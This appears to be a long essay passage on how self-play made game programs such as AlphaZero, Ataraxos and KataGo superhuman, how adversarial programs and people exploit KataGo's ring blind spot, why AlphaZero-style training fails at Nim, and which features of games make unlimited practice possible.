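The loop works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone. The network may rate a move highly even though it loses a piece two moves later, but 800 simulations will often reveal the problem. The network then learns to avoid such moves without searching, so the next search starts from better estimates and can find even better moves. The results of the games also matter, because without them the network would learn only from its own estimates. If the search rarely improves on the network's first choice, the network learns little from it, and self-play can fail even at Nim, a simple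 game of taking objects from heaps.

In AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that learned only Go, a newly trained network had to score 55% against the best network so far before it could generate self-play games. AlphaZero skips this test and always uses its latest network. It still won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

Plaat finds it surprising that one design could learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, since earlier programs had relied on methods specific to each game. But DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so the millions of games the chess copy played did not improve the shogi copy.

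### Practice measured in lifetimes

A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play 182,500 games. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, about 241 times as many.

The table compares it with AlphaGo Zero and two Stratego programs: DeepNash, from DeepMind, and Ataraxos, from researchers at four American universities. The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer* gives the number of games for DeepNash, and Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) gives the number for Ataraxos. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) gives both programs' training times.

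| Program | Game | Self-play games | Training time | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (short run) | Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | 27 |
| AlphaZero | Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 115 |
| AlphaZero | shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 132 |
| AlphaZero | chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 241 |
| DeepNash | Stratego | 5.5 billion | 2–3 months | 30,000 |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | 163 million | 1 week | 890 |

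AlphaZero needed so little time because 5,000 of Google's specialized chips generated games at once. One chip would have needed about five years for the chess games alone. So the machine's advantage in practising comes more from playing thousands of games in parallel and training one network on all of them than from playing each game quickly. People can study each other's games but can't pool their experience this way.

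AlphaZero overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training. If it generated games at a steady rate, it had by then played about 20 million, more than 100 human lifetimes' worth.

### Stratego: fewer games and a stronger program

In Stratego each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including soldiers of different ranks, bombs and a flag, and tries to capture the other side's flag. Players can see where the enemy pieces are but learn what a piece is only when it attacks or is attacked. They can bluff, for example by advancing a weak piece as if it were strong.

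DeepNash learned Stratego entirely from self-play. Google DeepMind (2022) reported that it had reached an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on Gravon, the biggest online Stratego platform. That is a very strong result, but a high ranking on one platform doesn't show that DeepNash could consistently beat the world's best players, and Infobae says it never did.

When players hide information, self-play can cycle through the same strategies without improving. For example, a program learning rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself might start by playing mostly rock. It then learns that paper wins more often and switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but however long the program practises this way, it gets no closer to an even mix of the three moves, which no opponent can exploit.

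DeepNash's training method was designed to converge on a stable strategy. It penalized the program for moving too far from a reference strategy. Once play stabilized, the resulting strategy became the new reference. In small games this process leads to a Nash equilibrium, and DeepMind hoped it would get close to one in Stratego.

The Ataraxos team used a simpler remedy. According to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026), the program made large changes to its strategy after early games and smaller ones as training went on. The researchers also rewarded variety in its setups and moves, so that it would not settle on a predictable strategy too soon.

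According to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, researchers had long assumed that algorithms built on game theory would clearly outperform simple *policy gradient* methods of this kind. Policy gradient methods make a move more likely if it led to a better result than expected and less likely if it led to a worse one. Some of the Ataraxos researchers took part in a study that tested this assumption on smaller games with hidden information. In that study, carefully tuned policy gradients did at least as well as several of the specialized methods.

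Ataraxos also searches before it moves, while DeepNash relied on its network alone. Search is hard in Stratego because there are so many possible setups. The best poker programs track a probability for every hand the opponent might hold, and in two-player Texas hold'em there are 1,225 such hands when a player has seen only their own cards. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, chrisg777 (2025) reports from a lecture by Samuel Sokota, the lead researcher, that a Stratego player can start from about 10^33 arrangements. No computer can store a probability for each of them.

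Ataraxos uses a separate *belief network* to guess at the arrangements instead of listing them. Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (2026) reports that the network produces a set of likely arrangements based on how the opponent has moved each piece, and that the program then tests its own possible moves against those arrangements and chooses one based on the results. If the opponent has protected a piece for a dozen moves, the network may treat it as more likely to be valuable, or it may allow for a bluff.

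Another network sets up the pieces at the start of the game, placing them one square at a time. It learns only from whether the game is won or lost.

These changes made training far cheaper. Training took a week on 16 Nvidia H100 graphics processors, plus four days on four more for the belief network. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026) puts the cost below $8,000 at 2025 rental prices. The researchers estimate that repeating DeepNash's training would cost between $3 million and $4.5 million, at least 375 times as much. Ataraxos played about 34 times fewer games, so each game must also have cost at least 11 times less. Much of that saving per game probably comes from a simulator that runs on graphics processors and plays millions of moves a second. Neither total seems to include salaries or failed experiments.

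### Ataraxos against the best human player

In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. This score of 85% corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points, although 20 games give only a rough estimate.

In the game archive on the Ataraxos team's website, Max Roelofs, a three-time runner-up at the world championship, says margins at the top of human play are very small because players have to take risks. Ataraxos also played participants who challenged it at the 2025 world championship. InternetUA reports 38 wins in 40 games and Infobae reports 39 wins and two losses, a win rate of about 95% in both cases.

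Niemeijer's one advantage was that he knew Ataraxos would play a fixed strategy throughout, so he could look for weaknesses between games during the three-week series. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had earlier worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for the program. If people learn much more from each game than machines do, the series was a chance to show it, but Niemeijer won only once. Twenty games may have been too few to find a weakness and practise exploiting it.

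In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) call this level of play "vastly superhuman". The results support "superhuman", but the AI is not unbeatable, since Niemeijer won a game against it.

Because Ataraxos never studied human games, it also plays differently from people. Spider's Web reports that it uses some popular bluffs less often than people do, takes risks that experienced players avoid, and keeps pieces that people often give up early. Gabriele Farina, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a person may panic when their most valuable piece is exposed, while Ataraxos doesn't overreact or give away its other secrets. That resembles the steadiness Shannon expected of machines, but here it came from practice, and different training could have produced a program that overreacts every time.

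The comparison with DeepNash shows that a better method can more than make up for 34 times less practice. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the team changed the training, setup, search and simulator together. Slashdot calls the belief network the key advantage. If so, much of the gain came from more computation during the game, although the belief network also had to be trained through self-play.

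### Generals.io and Fog of War chess

Research from 2026 on another game, Generals.io, gives a clearer idea of how much extra practice helps. Two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's general. They see only their own squares and the squares next to them. Each player can make one move every half second, so a program can't win with bursts of inhuman speed as the early AlphaStar could, although it may still waste fewer turns than a person.

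*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days on four graphics processors. The program then played on the public ladder for two months, winning 946 of 1,147 rated games and coming first in all ten weekly standings. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, and the other top-rated player, shimatetsu, by 32 to 18. The result against shimatetsu is weaker evidence, because an evenly matched player would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time.

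So the program is superhuman, but the best human still beat it in about a quarter of their games.

*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, from Charles University, reports 260 billion timesteps of training. Games lasted about 730 turns on average, so the program must have played hundreds of millions of them. The researchers made this practical by rewriting the simulator. The new version can play almost 43 million turns a second on one graphics processor when both sides move at random, about 4,900 times as many as the old one could on an ordinary processor.

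Even so, playing more games did not help at the beginning, because a program that moves at random almost never finds and captures a distant general, so it has almost no wins to learn from. The researchers therefore designed a training sequence that started the two generals between two and six squares apart and moved them further apart in stages, once the program was winning at least 60% of its test games against a random opponent.

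Later, practice could replace human guidance. The researchers' previous program had learned from games between people and from bonus points for intermediate goals, and it reached only the top 25 on the ladder. The new program used neither and won 22 of 23 games against it, losing the other because of a connection failure. In a separate test, bonus points gave a program a lead of about 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training, but the lead shrank to 90 after 48 hours.

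Straka and colleagues also measured two techniques that the Ataraxos team had used. One is to play with an average of the network's recent versions instead of the latest one. After the earliest stage of training, the average was 65 Elo points stronger overall, perhaps because it retains ways to beat styles of play that the latest version no longer encounters.

The other technique is to learn only from the moves whose results differed most from the network's predictions. Many of the skipped moves come from games that one side has already effectively won. After 24 hours, programs trained this way were 150 to 250 Elo points stronger than those that learned from every move. The gain came from playing more games in the same time, up to twice as many, rather than from learning more from each game. At this early stage, doubling the amount of practice added up to about 200 points.

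In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, report that the program Obscuro is significantly stronger at this game than the previous best program and than human players, including the world's best. They credit new search methods for games with hidden information. Like Ataraxos, Obscuro suggests that how a program searches during a game can matter as much as how many games it has played.

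Self-play is less reliable when a program has to work with people, because copies that practise together can develop private signals that no person would understand. Clubic notes that an AI beat world champions at bridge in 2022, but only in a simplified form without the bidding that human partners use to tell each other about their cards. In Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, Meta's program Cicero finished in the top 10% of an online league, and its creator described it as human-level rather than superhuman.

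### Learning more from fewer games

People need far fewer games than AlphaZero did to become strong at chess. A grandmaster has played thousands of serious games, or perhaps tens of thousands counting fast ones, but not millions. After 182,500 games, the most our imaginary player could manage in a lifetime, AlphaZero was only 0.4% of the way through its chess training. In that sense people have far better *sample efficiency*, which is how much skill a player gains per game. Counting games also understates AlphaZero's experience, because it ran 800 simulations before each move.

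This comparison is slightly unfair to the machine, because people don't learn chess by starting from random moves. A beginner already knows what it means to attack, defend and set a trap, and a teacher soon explains why it is a bad idea to bring the queen out too early. Books pass on lessons from countless games that other people played. AlphaZero had to work all of this out through self-play, and during training it independently discovered the 12 most common human openings. It therefore used some of its 44 million games to learn what a person can get from an afternoon's reading.

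Defenders of the machine can also reply that sample efficiency doesn't affect the result of a match. I think they are right for chess, Stratego and any other game with an accurate simulator that costs little to run. If $8,000 buys enough practice to beat the best player in the world, it hardly matters that the player needed fewer games to learn.

But the reply holds only if the machine can practise the game before playing it. Sony's table tennis robot, for example, needs new shots from strong human players, and the supply is limited. Sample efficiency matters even more when a player meets a new game and every attempt counts.

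### Games without instructions

In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation hoped that its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. *Schema* (2026) describes it as a set of puzzle games on a 64×64 grid, in which players have to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways. Twenty-five games are public, and the foundation doesn't release the other 110 for general use, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

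*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring. For each level a system completes, the foundation counts its actions, including those spent learning how the game works. It compares that count with a baseline from people who were also new to the game, then squares the ratio. If the baseline is 20 actions and a program takes 40, the program scores (20/40)², or 25%. A program that needed a million attempts would score almost nothing, however well it played in the end.

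In a 2025 preview of the benchmark, the best system used reinforcement learning and scored 12.58%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). More than 1,200 people played over 3,900 of the preview games, most of them successfully.

Some of that gap may have been due more to perception than to learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes how researchers recreated the logic of five public games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. The text games weren't exact copies, since some of the original puzzles are spatial, and five games is a small sample. Still, the result suggests that the original scores exaggerated how much faster people learn.

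Gemini probably learned these games in so few steps because of its enormous earlier training. The step count excludes that training, just as it excludes the years people spend learning about objects, goals and other games. Prior knowledge helps to explain why people need so little practice, and it may also reduce the practice machines need. Gemini's training seems to have prepared it for games that came without instructions, whereas AlphaZero's chess games did not help it play shogi.

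## How well-practised machines still lose

KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play, is far stronger than any professional. In 2022 researchers built a second program that beat it in more than 97% of games, even though the second program loses to amateurs. The second program wins because KataGo, despite all its practice, still misjudges one kind of position.

### What self-play leaves out

A self-play program learns from the positions that arise in its own games. If a type of position rarely arises, training does little to correct the program's mistakes in it.

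Self-play can reinforce a mistake. Suppose the network wrongly rates a certain kind of group of stones as safe. The copy playing against that group uses the same network, so it predicts that an attack will fail and plays elsewhere. The group survives, and the network trains on one more game in which such a group survived. Random moves in training sometimes start an attack, but random play will rarely complete one that needs ten accurate moves in a row.

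A program can have a high average score against ordinary opponents and still be exploitable, because exploitability depends on how it does against the best-prepared opponent. Suppose a program misjudges a position that comes up in one of every 100,000 ordinary games, and always loses when it does. Correcting the mistake would raise its average score by only 0.001 percentage points. But an opponent who can bring about the position in nine games out of ten will win all nine.

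There were still good reasons to think Go programs were safe from this. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, point out that idealized versions of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, and that real self-play should already have found the easy exploits. Other researchers had argued that strength in games like Go becomes more *transitive* as players improve, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. If so, any program that beats KataGo should easily beat amateurs.

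Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, distinguish two kinds of mastery that can look the same in match results. A *champion* gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, while an *expert* finds the best move in every legal position. They compare the champion to a fighter who is superb on open savanna and hopeless in the jungle, but who can always make the opponent fight on the savanna. An opponent can beat such a champion only by finding a way to steer the game into positions it plays badly.

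Even very strong programs can miss a forced checkmate. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game between Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela's network rated a different move higher, and its search had not found the checkmate after examining more than a million positions. A conventional alpha-beta search would usually find it almost instantly.

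### How a weak program beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program, which they call an *adversary*, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The method resembles AlphaZero's self-play, with three changes:

- The adversary played KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.
- When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. In ordinary self-play, a program assumes that the opponent will choose moves the way it does.
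- The adversary first met an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, the researchers moved it on to a later version, and then let KataGo search more before each move.

The researchers could see how KataGo's network evaluated any position, but their method did not use the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program can do the same.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo had trained on, players get no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary left such stones scattered through KataGo's territory. KataGo passed without removing them, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. After its last move, KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%.

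This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search, though its training used only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The attack stopped working once KataGo searched even a little. The researchers then blocked it completely with a rule against passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The adversary found a weakness in how KataGo judges the stones on the board.

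### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary wins by capturing a very large group that forms a ring, in four steps:

1. It builds a small group of its own.
2. It lures KataGo into surrounding that group, so that KataGo's stones link up in a ring.
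3. It surrounds the ring from outside.
4. It cuts off the ring's escape before KataGo defends, and captures it.

It also needs to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Wang and colleagues call this the *cyclic attack*. For most of a typical game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

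The attack still worked when KataGo searched far more than it needs to beat any person. The numbers of simulations here are per move, where one simulation is one trip through the search tree:

| KataGo's search | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched version) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million simulations | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million simulations | 50 | 72% |

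Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations and gave it a billion for a single move. It chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary is a weak Go player. In a month on a public server, it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary. Strength in Go is therefore not transitive, even when one of the players is superhuman.

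Nobody has fully explained why rings cause the problem. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. Wang and colleagues compared what happens inside the network when a position contains a ring and when changing one stone breaks the ring. The network processes the two positions similarly for 25 layers, then very differently in a small part of the 26th. This shows where to look for the mistake but doesn't explain what the network is computing there.

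### From one program to others, and to people

The same adversary, with no further training, won eight of 132 games against Leela Zero and five of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. The win rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's. A beginner-level player should win none of these games.

People did much better. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a customized KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that head start, a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and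 FineArt.

Pelrine could repeat the win because the weakness is a general pattern that a person can understand, and doesn't depend on one sequence of moves. This also makes the weakness much harder to fix than the winning lines Shannon worried about in 1950, which a program can avoid by sometimes choosing a different move.

### Three attempts to fix it

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version that ran 4,096 simulations per move. It still won by capturing rings of stones, but in a slightly different way.

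Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **Practice from chosen positions.** They took KataGo versions from December 2023 and May 2024, which had had more than twice as much of this special practice as the one from May 2023.
- **An arms race.** They trained KataGo against an adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Adversaries supplied the opposition in 18% of KataGo's training games.
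- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network processes the board mostly by combining information from neighbouring points. The researchers trained a new Go program on a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. If the neighbour-by-neighbour design had caused the problem, this program should have been safe.

Each defence stopped or greatly weakened the older attacks, and each lost to new ones:

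| Defended program | New attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

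The "gift" attack was a new type of attack. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, predicting that it will capture one back. But the rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier position, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network even receives a signal marking the forbidden moves.

The other successful attacks all used rings, which differed in size, location and the stones inside. These differences are minor to a person, and someone who has learned to defend against one ring can defend against them all. KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings but not the general idea.

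The vision transformer's losses are the best clue to the cause of the weakness. Its developers had trained it only on its own games, so it shared neither KataGo's design nor its training games, yet the original adversary beat it in 2.5% of games without having trained against it. Tseng and colleagues therefore consider self-play a likely cause. An opponent that has the same strength and judges positions the same way may never attack a ring that the program wrongly judges safe.

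The defences still helped. The newly trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096, and further training stopped helping. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 simulations, so anyone playing it on an ordinary computer could set it to search more. But the last attacker in the arms race won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations, after about a quarter as much training computation as the program it was attacking.

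Learning to stop a known attack takes relatively little computation. During the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much. So a developer with enough money could collect a much larger variety of attacks and train against all of them, and Tseng and colleagues think this might eventually work. But the developer would have to find every attack, because an opponent needs only one that the developer missed.

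### Nim: a simple rule that practice didn't find

Finding the weakness in KataGo took a specially trained opponent. The same style of training can fail without any attack in Nim, a much simpler game where researchers can check every move against the known right answer. Ars Technica covered this research, by Zhou and Riis, in *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (March 2026).

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing as many counters as they like from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the best move, write each heap's size in binary, as a sum of eights, fours, twos and ones. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

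| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Number of 1s** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The winning rule is to leave an even number of 1s in every column. Here the eights and ones columns each have an odd number, so the winning move is to remove the whole heap of 9, which makes both even.

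The rule works because every move changes at least one digit in a single heap, so a player who faces all-even columns has to make at least one of them odd. The other player can always make them even again by picking a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and changing that heap's digit in every odd column. This always makes the heap smaller, so the move is legal. The empty board has only even columns, so the player who follows the rule takes the last counter.

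Zhou and Riis wrote their own version of AlphaZero and trained it on this game with five, six and seven heaps. Besides having the program play its own earlier versions, they checked how often its network could tell a won position from a lost one:

| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Positions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | over 60% |
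| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

A result of 50% is no better than tossing a coin. With seven heaps, the network's choice of moves was also hardly better than random. Yet the seven-heap program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have thought the program was improving.

Even with five heaps, the program misjudged some positions. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the largest heap. The network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight, which loses. In more than four million simulations, the search tried the winning move only about nine times.

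The rule for winning Nim depends on *parity*, whether a number is odd or even, which is unusually hard to learn from examples. In chess or Go, you can usually make a reasonable guess about who is ahead from half the board, and a network can start with such rough guesses and refine them. In Nim, hiding a single heap can make it impossible to tell who is winning from the rest. A network that has learned only part of the pattern is no better at picking the winner, so it can't improve gradually through training.

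Self-play makes parity even harder for a network to learn. In early games both sides play almost at random, so a player in a winning position often loses, and the program records the position as a loss. In chess, a network can average out such errors over many similar positions, but when it is learning parity, even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce it to guessing. The search then rarely improves on the network's choices, so training stalls.

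Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers replaced the five-heap network with a table that stored a separate entry for every position. The table chose the best move about twice as often as the network but was no better at telling won positions from lost ones. In the second, they kept the five heaps but let each player take only from certain ones. Parity no longer matters in that game, because the best plan is to take one counter at a time and so run out of moves last. The program learned this within ten rounds of training.

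The experiments support a narrower claim than Ars Technica's report, which describes an entire category of games in which AlphaGo's training method fails. Zhou and Riis, who say they were not trying to prove the method can't master Nim, tested one small network on eight processors, whereas DeepMind used thousands of specialized chips for AlphaZero. The wider claim rests on a theorem that every position in an *impartial* game, where both players always have the same moves available, is equivalent to a single Nim heap. The theorem doesn't imply that every such game is equally hard to learn, since a program could master a small one by memorizing it.

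A programmer can write Nim's parity rule in one line, and the resulting program will win every game it starts from a winning position, so Nim does not show that people outplay machines in general. But somebody had to work out the rule first. The mathematician Charles Bouton published it in 1901, and the self-play program did not find it on the larger boards.

### Three other kinds of human win

People have beaten famous programs without knowing of any general weakness like KataGo's. What we can learn from each win depends on the conditions and on whether anyone could repeat it.

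Lee Sedol won one game against AlphaGo in 2016, the fourth, without a handicap. His 78th move, an unexpected stone played into the middle of AlphaGo's position, turned the game in his favour. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo's next move was a mistake, but its estimate of its chances stayed high until about move 87. KataGo was similarly overconfident about rings. But Lee had found one brilliant move in one position, and no one could turn it into a method for winning the next game.

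When OpenAI let the public play its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, in 2019, people won a small fraction of the games. Any program with a small chance of losing will lose some games over a long series, so those wins alone don't show that the program had a particular weakness. Repeated wins by the same team with the same plan would be better evidence of a weakness.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul. The Korea Times reports that he had spent months studying the program. He also had a large head start of two extra stones on the board, worth about 18 points according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*.

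The time limits also favoured Shin Jin-seo. He had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and, as Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports, could not calculate during his turns. These limits probably weakened KataGo only a little, because Korea JoongAng Daily reports that it can examine about 26,000 variations in 20 seconds.

Broadcasters' computer estimates gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of each game, but they assume far better play than a person can keep up for five hours. He lost the first game after a mistake in one corner. In the second, he and KataGo played a standard opening sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled about a quarter of the board within minutes. This left KataGo less room to create complications, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo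 With 4.5-Point Win*. Shin won by 4.5 points, so KataGo had made up most of its 18-point deficit. He won the third game by 11.5 points.

Shin had found a sensible way to protect a lead, but it doesn't help a player who starts without one. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that he said before the match, "It is currently impossible to beat artificial intelligence in an even game." Afterwards he told reporters that he still couldn't say with confidence that he would consistently beat KataGo with two stones. Three games are too few to settle whether he would, because a player with only a 30% chance of winning each game would still win at least two out of three about 22% of the time.

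Some headlines left out the handicap, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. PC Gamer also wrongly calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, which Pelrine had beaten years earlier. Pelrine gave a KataGo program nine stones and won, while Shin, a far better player, received two and won narrowly. Knowing one serious weakness made more difference than the gap in skill between an amateur expert and the best player in the world.

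### Unlimited attempts against a fixed program

A program that never changes gives its opponents time to find its weaknesses. Suppose a winning line comes up by accident once in 10,000 games, and a thousand people each play the program ten times a day. Someone will stumble on it about once a day on average. If they notice why they won and publish the game, others can repeat it. The program will keep losing because it doesn't learn from its defeats, whereas a human champion would learn to avoid the trap after a few losses.

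The history of KataGo supports only half of this argument. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before a machine found it. That search took the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on a single graphics processor. Pim Niemeijer had three weeks to look for flaws in a fixed Stratego program and won only one game in 20. People seem to be poor at finding such weaknesses in strong programs, but very good at using them once shown how. Players online also found new kinds of ring after KataGo's first special training, and its developers added these to the practice positions.

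This also makes it less clear what "superhuman" means for Go programs. In 2022 KataGo would have beaten any professional who played normal Go, but it might have lost most of its games against strong players who knew the cyclic attack. Its play was superhuman only against opponents who didn't know about this weakness, and anyone could learn about it by reading the research.

Defenders of the machines reply that developers can change a program. The simplest change is to let it search more, and this does help. In eight of ten losing positions that Wang and colleagues studied, KataGo found a winning move when they raised its limit from 1,600 simulations to 500,000. But the adversary then learned to set traps that took more moves to close, and some of those worked even when KataGo ran a billion simulations.

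Switching at random between versions of a program protects better against narrow tricks than against broad ones. Wang and colleagues found that an attack trained on one version of KataGo often failed against a much earlier version, so switching would make the program harder to prepare for. But it would not remove a weakness that all the versions share, and attacks using rings of stones worked against every strong Go program that the researchers and other players tried.

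Retraining is the most promising defence, because it has stopped every attack that developers knew about. Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating a program while opponents are still probing it, so that no opponent gets unlimited attempts at the same version. They also suggest DeepNash's training method, which aims for a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Either approach could make Go programs unbeatable in practice again, even against people who have studied the attacks. But developers would need to test each new version against newly trained attackers, because every defended version of KataGo in these experiments beat the old attacks and then lost to a new one.

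## What games provide that most real work does not

The researchers who found ways to beat KataGo and the developers who repaired it could play thousands of games and learn immediately who had won each one. Nobody can restart a company from the same point a thousand times to find out which decisions work best. How far the argument from unlimited practice applies beyond games depends on how many of these features other kinds of work share.

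### Conditions for unlimited practice

A program can practise almost without limit if its task meets five conditions:

- **Known rules.** Somebody can write down exactly what each action does.
- **An exact simulator.** Software reproduces the task so faithfully that practice is as good as the real thing.
- **Free restarts.** Failure costs almost nothing, and the program can try again from the same position.
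- **Quick results.** The program soon finds out how an attempt went.
- **A score that is the goal itself.** A higher score always means a better job.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed similar advantages in his 2017 essay *AlphaGo, in Context*. Besides Go's perfect simulator and clear, quick results, he included the absence of chance and hidden information, a limited set of separate moves, short games of about 200 moves, and the large collection of human games available to AlphaGo's developers.

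Most of these extra advantages turned out to be optional. AlphaZero needed no human games, Ataraxos handles hidden pieces, and backgammon programs handle dice. OpenAI Five played games that lasted thousands of actions, and Ace moves its arm continuously instead of choosing from a list of moves. But all these programs had a simulator and a clear, quick result. Ace's simulator was the least exact, and Sony still needs human opponents to correct it.

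The psychologist Robin Hogarth asked when experience gives people good intuitions. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) explains his distinction between *kind* domains, where feedback is accurate and reliable, and *wicked* ones, where it is absent or biased. Hogarth's example of a kind domain is weather forecasting. His best-known example of a wicked one is an early twentieth-century New York doctor famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands between patients, so he was probably infecting them himself. Because his predictions kept coming true, more practice could only make him more confident.

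Hogarth and two colleagues later refined the idea in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, whose abstract is quoted in Brooker's *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019). People learn in one setting and use what they learned in another, and the environment is kind if the two match closely. By this definition, even self-play can be partly wicked. KataGo, for example, practised under exactly the rules it would later face, but against opponents that shared its blind spots.

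Six kinds of work compare roughly as follows:

| | Known rules | Exact simulator | Free restarts | Quick results | Score is the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Proving a given theorem | yes | yes | yes | usually | yes |
| Programming | mostly | often | usually | usually | partly |
| Driving | partly | no | only in simulation | except for rare accidents | partly |
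| Medical research | partly | no | rarely | rarely | partly |
| Running a company | partly | no | no | rarely | partly |

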